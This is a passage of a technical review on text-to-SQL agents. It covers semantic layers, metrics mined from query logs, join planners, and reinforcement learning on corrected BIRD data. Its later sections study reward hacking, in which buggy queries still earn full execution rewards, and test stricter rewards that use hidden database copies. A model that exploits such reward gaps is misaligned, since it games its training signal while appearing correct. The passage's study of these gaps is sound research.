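*Analytics Agent Bench* (Sikaria, 1 December 2026) casts doubt on how much descriptions help with joins. Himanshu Sikaria's team tested its own company's analytics agent on that company's sales and marketing data, using 107 questions that staff had asked. The team fixed the right answers in advance by running correct SQL on a frozen copy of the data and checking the results against dashboards that the business already trusted. The agent had the same SQL tool in every test, and only the information it was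 given changed. Refusals counted as misses.

One question was how much of the sales pipeline a conference had influenced. Given only table definitions, the agent produced a figure 4.4 times too high. It added each deal's value once per person (fan-out), and it also counted deals older than the conference and people who registered but didn't attend. The marketing staff knew the rules that would have prevented these errors, but no table contained them.

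The team tried eight kinds of information. Five described the data, among them the bare table definitions, generated documentation, semantic views written by hand, and an ontology (a formal map of the business's concepts and how they relate). The other three showed the agent SQL that analysts had run in the past. The best of these was a set of metric definitions that the team's software had mined from the query log and checked against the database. Sikaria gives percentages, from which these counts follow:

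| Information given to the agent | All 107 questions | 61 that need a join | 46 that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 34 (32%) | 7 | 27 |
| Best added description | 47 (44%) | at most 11 | at least 36 |
| Metrics mined from past SQL | 89 (83%) | 50 | 39 |

The descriptions helped a lot on single-table questions but hardly at all on joins, where none of them scored above 18%. Nearly all of the mined metrics' advantage came from join questions. In another comparison, the agent scored 84% when given metrics written as SQL and 75% when given the same metrics in English. That entire gap also came from join questions. Unlike SQL, English can leave out which keys to match and what to count once.

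Staff had already asked the test questions, and analysts had presumably answered many of them with SQL that went into the same log. Some mined metrics may therefore contain nearly the whole answer to a test question. A company where people keep asking similar questions would get the same benefit, but the 83% is weak evidence about questions that nobody has asked before.

The agent also read the semantic views as text and queried the database without a compiler in between, so it could misapply the rules. The low scores are evidence against relying on the model to infer joins from written descriptions, but they don't show whether a layer that builds the joins would have done better on the 61 questions.

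TK-Boost, the system by Agarwal and colleagues, rests on a similar idea, but its lessons come from an agent's failures on practice questions whose right answers somebody has to know. Sikaria's metrics come from work the analysts had already done. The mined metrics gained far more than TK-Boost did, but their baseline was an agent given only table definitions, while TK-Boost improved existing agents on public benchmarks. Neither TK-Boost's lessons nor mined metrics exist for a database with no history.

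### Missing keys, upkeep and gaps

A graph planner needs foreign keys, which many databases don't declare. In the larger schemas that Mishra and colleagues built for *DRL*, 23% to 41% of the join paths are undeclared. They chose that range to imitate company databases, so it isn't a measurement of real ones.

A planner can guess missing links between tables, but it may guess wrong. When a schema has fewer than two foreign keys, SchemaGraphSQL links any two tables that share a column with "id" in its name. If the shop's keys were undeclared, this rule would recover all four correct links but add a false one between order_lines and payments, since both have an order_id. The shortest path from products to payments would then skip the orders table, and the join would pair every line of an order with every payment for it. LuthorSQL's higher weight for inferred keys is a better compromise, but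 it still depends on a correct guess when no declared route exists.

People also have to write and maintain the rules. In Sikaria's test, the hand-built setups took about 160 hours and scored near the bottom. Hui (2026), whose company sells a tool for such agents, argues in *We gave our agent the exact metric definition* that the hard part is keeping this information correct as the database changes. For example, if the shop split its orders table in two, as in the changes EvoSchema simulates, a planner that reads the current keys would find the new path, but someone would have to edit every stored metric and view that mentions orders.total. Metrics mined from the query log have a related weakness, because old queries in the log still use the old structure.

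Every fixed system also fails to cover some questions. LuthorSQL's form can't express 15% of BIRD's questions, and dbt Labs' layer couldn't express three of the company's own eleven questions. Memon and colleagues pass a question to Opus 5.5 whenever their system's confidence is low. On 227 questions about databases published after Opus's training, the combination scored 94.3%, compared with 97.4% for Opus alone, and cost 20% less. For a company with a strong model and a modest number of questions, the planner is therefore more useful for saving money than for avoiding errors.

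Much of the favourable evidence on semantic layers comes from companies that sell them or something similar. Muller-Molina, writing for the vendor Bodo, reports that Bodo's tool answered dbt Labs' 11 questions correctly in all 20 repetitions. The repetitions show that the tool is consistent, but they cover only 11 questions. Even if those were a random sample of the questions a company might ask, a perfect score would be compatible with failing on up to about 24% of the rest.

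## Does training on better data remove these errors?

Verifiers, correction loops and planners all leave the model that writes the SQL as it is. Training changes the model itself. For text-to-SQL, researchers now mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt:

1. The model writes several queries for one training question, often eight or sixteen.
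2. A program runs each query on the training database and compares its result with the gold query's result.
3. A query with a matching result earns a reward of 1, and any other query earns 0.
4. The training algorithm makes the rewarded queries more likely and the others less likely, then moves to the next question.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each query with the others in its group:

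A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

R is the query's reward, and A is its advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the query's probability. Suppose the model writes four queries for the shop's revenue. Two sum the order totals and get 180, which earns each a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. The other two join order_lines first and get 380, which earns each a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. Training therefore makes the needless join less likely.

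If all four queries are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *COAL-SQL* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened with 15.1% of its training questions at the start. Most of these questions needed nested queries, joins of several tables or combined aggregations. For such questions, a stronger model writes a worked solution and the smaller model trains on it.

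### Correcting the answer key first

A faulty gold query reverses the reward. If the annotator forgot a DISTINCT, a correct query gets a reward of 0 and a query with the same mistake gets 1.

In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data*, Zhu and colleagues trained a model to match BIRD's human score. Their recipe, ReViSQL, starts with 2,500 examples drawn at random from BIRD's training set. An agent built on o3 looked for faults in each example. An expert examined the example before reading the agent's report and wrote a correction, which a second expert checked. About 16% of the first corrections failed that check, and some examples needed four rounds. The agent could not have done the job alone because it found only a quarter of all the faults, although about 91% of those it flagged were real.

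The experts found faults in 61% of the examples. They changed the gold query in 52%, the question in 26% and the note of outside knowledge in 18%. For example, one question asked how many men had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes, but the gold query joined users to their tweets, kept tweets with more than 10 likes, and counted tweets instead of people.

The researchers then trained Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested it on two corrected versions of the same 498 BIRD development questions, one with only the gold queries corrected and the other with the questions and notes corrected too. The table gives execution accuracy in percent. The values in the first three rows are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

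| Training data for Kimi K2.6 | Gold queries corrected | Questions and notes corrected too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 85 |
| BIRD's published training set, refined reward | 74 | 80 |
| Corrected examples, plain reward | 89 | 90 |
| Corrected examples, refined reward | 91.4 | 93.8 |
| The same model, voting over 16 queries | 93.0 | 94.2 |

Training on BIRD's published training set made the model worse than no training at all, even though that set has nearly four times as many examples as the corrected one. In one test, a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly on only 5 of the 30 questions that required it, because it had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes.

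The best scores match the human score of 92.96%, which comes from BIRD's own test set. The model reached these scores without a schema linker, planner or separate repair step, though it could run up to five rounds of trial queries before answering.

All four researchers had also helped to correct the test questions, so the model may have learned their conventions on ties, duplicates and missing values. Zhu and Kang (2026) partly controlled for this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained five models on 600 BIRD examples, once as published and once corrected, and tested them on questions that only Arcwise's experts had corrected. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected data. An algorithm designed to tolerate wrong labels did not reliably close the gap.

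### What the trained model still gets wrong

After voting, the best ReViSQL model gave 64 wrong answers across the two versions of the test. These came from 43 different questions, because the model got many questions wrong in both versions. Two of the researchers sorted the errors by cause.

| Cause | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous question: which columns or format to return | 20 |
| Ambiguous question: what to aggregate or filter | 15 |
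| Ambiguous question: which column or value it means | 9 |
| Model misread the schema or stored values | 12 |
| Model made a mistake in a join, the output or an aggregation | 5 |
| Model ignored the note | 3 |

Only 5 of the 996 answers contain a clear join, output or aggregation error. One of the five used an inner join that dropped valid rows.

Whether a case counts as ambiguous or as an error is partly a matter of judgement, and the people who classified the cases had also built the model. One of the 44 cases they classed as ambiguous is a question about "Fresno schools", where the gold query filters on the county and the model filtered on the city. Another asks about "single-bonded molecules", which could mean molecules with at least one single bond or molecules with only single bonds. The model's readings are defensible. But in 24 of the 44 cases the ambiguity is about which column to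 use or what to aggregate, and a user who meant the other reading still gets a wrong number.

Several of the 12 schema errors occurred because the model misread what a row or value represents. In one case, a table of school data also contained rows for whole districts, and the model listed those rows as schools. In another, it divided the sum of prices by the number of items, although each stored price was already a price per item.

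### Rewards for wrong queries

Even with a correct gold query, a wrong query can earn the reward by luck. In a pilot run, Zhu and colleagues compared each rewarded query with the gold query using VeriEQL, which searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. It found such a database for an average of 32.8% of rewarded queries, and this share did not fall during training.

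One rewarded query averaged the prices of order lines when the question required an average over orders. The customer had only single-line orders, so the two averages were equal.

The 32.8% may be too high, because the paper mentions no rules to keep the invented data realistic. Such rules noticeably reduced the disagreements that Tremante and colleagues found with a similar tool.

ReViSQL's refined reward is 0.8 instead of 1 when VeriEQL finds a difference. It also drops by 0.1 for each of two required steps the model skips: restating the note as conditions on the query, and checking the query against the note. Together these changes added 2.8 and 3.8 points on the two tests. ReViSQL does not report how much each change contributed.

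Comparing results can also be too lenient. *DualSQL* (2026) points out that the usual method turns both results into sets, which removes duplicate rows. A query whose join lists every customer three times would pass.

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, tested a stricter reward. Their program runs the model's query on the training database and on two or three hidden copies with altered data. In one case, the model was asked to count the customers who bought groceries, but its query counted orders. Every buyer in the training database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. On a copy where two customers had placed several orders, the right answer was 12 and the query returned 15.

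A test run before any training measured how often each reward would give full marks to queries with known bugs. It used invented retail databases with 50 customers each.

| Bug | Queries | Paid on one database (%) | Paid with hidden copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join that repeats rows | 208 | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Missing DISTINCT | 203 | 28.6 | 7.4 |
| Orders counted instead of customers | 134 | 24.6 | 10.4 |
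| Average over items instead of orders | 77 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| All 13 types | 1,814 | 29.5 | 16.8 |

The hidden copies rejected none of the 2,847 correct queries. A bigger database also helped, since only 0.8% of the buggy queries passed when it had 500 customers.

Training on the stricter reward did not produce a better model. In three runs, a 3.35-billion-parameter model answered 8.4% of the test questions correctly with the stricter reward and 11.7% with the ordinary one. On Spider, the stricter reward was 1.6 points ahead. Both gaps were within the variation between runs. The two rewards differed on only 5% to 7% of the queries the model wrote during training, so the training was nearly the same under both.

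A model this weak rarely writes queries good enough for subtle mistakes to matter, so a stricter reward may help a strong model more. ReViSQL's gain of about three points is some evidence for this, but part of that gain comes from the rules on using notes.

### Errors that never change the result

Some over-joined queries return the right answer on the training database every time. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, prove a theorem about errors that the reward doesn't register. For a reward R and a type of error e, they define the sensitivity

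RES(R, e) = | E[R | query has e] − E[R | query lacks e] |

which is the gap between the average reward of queries with the error and of queries without it.

If this gap is zero and the algorithm measures each reward against the overall average, queries with and without the error both have an average advantage of zero. Training then doesn't systematically make the error more or less common. The error's frequency can still change by chance, or because it tends to occur alongside other errors that do affect the reward.

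In the shop database, joining customers to orders before adding up the totals doesn't change the sum, because each order has exactly one customer. Suppose three of four queries return 180, and one of those three includes the needless join. All three get the same advantage, about +0.58, so training encourages the query with the needless join as much as the two without it.

That join is harmless. If every order in the training database had a single payment, joining payments would be harmless there too, but a model that learned to do it would cause a fan-out on a database where customers pay in instalments.

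To test the theorem, Nair and colleagues ran a simulation without a language model. Each simulated query starts with a 30% chance of a filter error and a 20% chance of a join error. When join errors never change the result, a reward based on results leaves their rate at 20% after 2,000 training steps, while the filter-error rate falls to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors change the result, the join-error rate falls to 5.4% by step 500. Adding a reward for error-free joins and filters lowers it to 2.1%.

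In the simulation, a join error survives training only if it almost never changes the query's result. Real join errors probably change results more often than that, because queries that joined unnecessary tables failed more often than the rest in Gong and colleagues' counts. A reward based on results would therefore discourage extra tables on average, even where the extra table did not cause the failure.

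The proposed join reward is

R_join = (size of the smallest join tree) / (size of the query's join tree)

and it drops to zero if any join condition is invalid. The smallest tree is the one that connects the tables the query needs. If size means the number of tables, the revenue query that adds order_lines scores 1/2. The researchers would combine this with the ordinary reward and give the ordinary one at least half the weight, so that a wrong query can't outscore a correct one.

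The formula has the same gaps as the SQLens rule it builds on. For example, it gives a full score to a fan-out between two tables when the question needs both. Like a graph planner, it also requires declared foreign keys.

Nobody has yet trained a language model with this reward. Besides the simulation, the paper's evidence is a reanalysis of the SQLens counts for four systems, none of which used reinforcement learning.

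### Training on altered schemas

In EvoSchema, Zhang and colleagues kept BIRD's training questions and added copies with altered schemas and, where necessary, altered gold queries. Their models learned directly from these examples, without rewards. The table gives execution accuracy in percent before and after the change in training data.

| Change in the test schema | Code Llama | Mistral | Llama 3 | SQLCoder |
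|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 → 57 | 59 → 58 | 55 → 51 | 58 → 58 |
| Add tables | 40 → 58 | 39 → 58 | 37 → 52 | 40 → 57 |
| Split tables | 38 → 46 | 36 → 48 | 40 → 41 | 43 → 49 |
| Merge tables | 43 → 45 | 45 → 46 | 42 → 44 | 47 → 46 |
| Rename tables | 56 → 55 | 55 → 56 | 52 → 50 | 56 → 55 |

The training almost eliminated the harm from irrelevant tables and reduced the harm from split tables. It did little for merged tables and slightly lowered some scores on unchanged schemas. People who read samples of Code Llama's answers saw the same pattern. When the schema had extra tables, training raised the share of correct answers from 46% to 62%.

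The training mostly fixed errors on the kinds of schema change it included. When the researchers left out the examples with altered tables, Code Llama's score for choosing the right tables fell from 89.0 to 58.9 on schemas with added tables. Adding only irrelevant tables to the prompts lowered the score on split tables from 72.0 to 67.3, while training on all the changes raised it to 81.6.

The test databases were new to the models, but most of the schema changes in both training and testing came from the same procedures. A real reorganisation could change a schema in ways that none of these procedures do. GPT-4 also handled extra tables well without this training.

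### How much carries over to a new schema?

Richardson's trained verifiers lost much of their advantage on databases they hadn't seen, and a model trained to write SQL might too. BIRD partly tests for this, since its training and test databases are different. But both sets reflect the same annotators' habits and have the same style of question and kind of helpful note.

Cai and colleagues trained two small models on BIRD's databases and also tested them on other databases. EHRSQL covers hospital records, and the Science Benchmark covers research policy, astrophysics and cancer research. Each cell gives accuracy before and after training, with the net share of wrong answers removed in brackets.

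| Test set | Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 50.9 → 64.9 (29%) | 42.0 → 61.8 (34%) |
| EHRSQL | 24.3 → 36.2 (16%) | 24.6 → 34.2 (13%) |
| Science Benchmark | 45.2 → 53.9 (16%) | 43.1 → 49.8 (12%) |
| Spider | 82.5 → 85.3 (16%) | 72.2 → 83.7 (41%) |

Training removed at most about half as large a share of the errors on the hospital and science databases as it did on BIRD. Llama's large gain on Spider is the exception. Some of the extra gain on BIRD may come from the models learning its annotators' habits, because the researchers trained and tested them on BIRD's uncorrected answers.

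*RingSQL* (Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues, 2026) avoids human labels by building both the gold query and a first version of the question from templates, so a language model only has to reword the question. Training on 5,000 such examples raised the average accuracy of four small models over six benchmarks from 67.2% to 69.8%, compared with 68.5% after training on 5,000 human-written examples from BIRD. Most of the six benchmarks are versions of Spider, and the templates were filled from Spider's databases, so this result too is mainly evidence about familiar kinds of schema.

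Spider 2.0 is the test closest to a company's database. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, on their corrected examples with the plain reward. It scored 11.8 points higher on Spider 2.0's SQLite questions and 14.0 points higher on its Snowflake questions than the same model trained on BIRD's uncorrected data. None of the training examples came from Spider 2.0, so the benefit of clean data extends to larger schemas and another SQL dialect.

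Those gains are measured against a model trained on faulty data. Training on faulty data left Kimi K2.6 worse than it was before training, and if it did the same to Qwen3-235B, part of the 12- and 14-point gains comes from avoiding that damage.

The absolute scores are also far from human level. On the SQLite set, the model answered 50 of 135 questions correctly (37.0%), three more than the best of five existing pipelines. On the Snowflake set it reached 55.6%, but only by voting over 128 queries per question. It also needed a separate step to select the relevant tables and columns, because the full schemas didn't fit in its prompt. Some of the misses will be due to errors in Spider 2.0's own answers. The researchers sorted failures by cause only for the BIRD questions, so it's unclear how many of the 85 misses on the SQLite set came from wrong joins or grouping.
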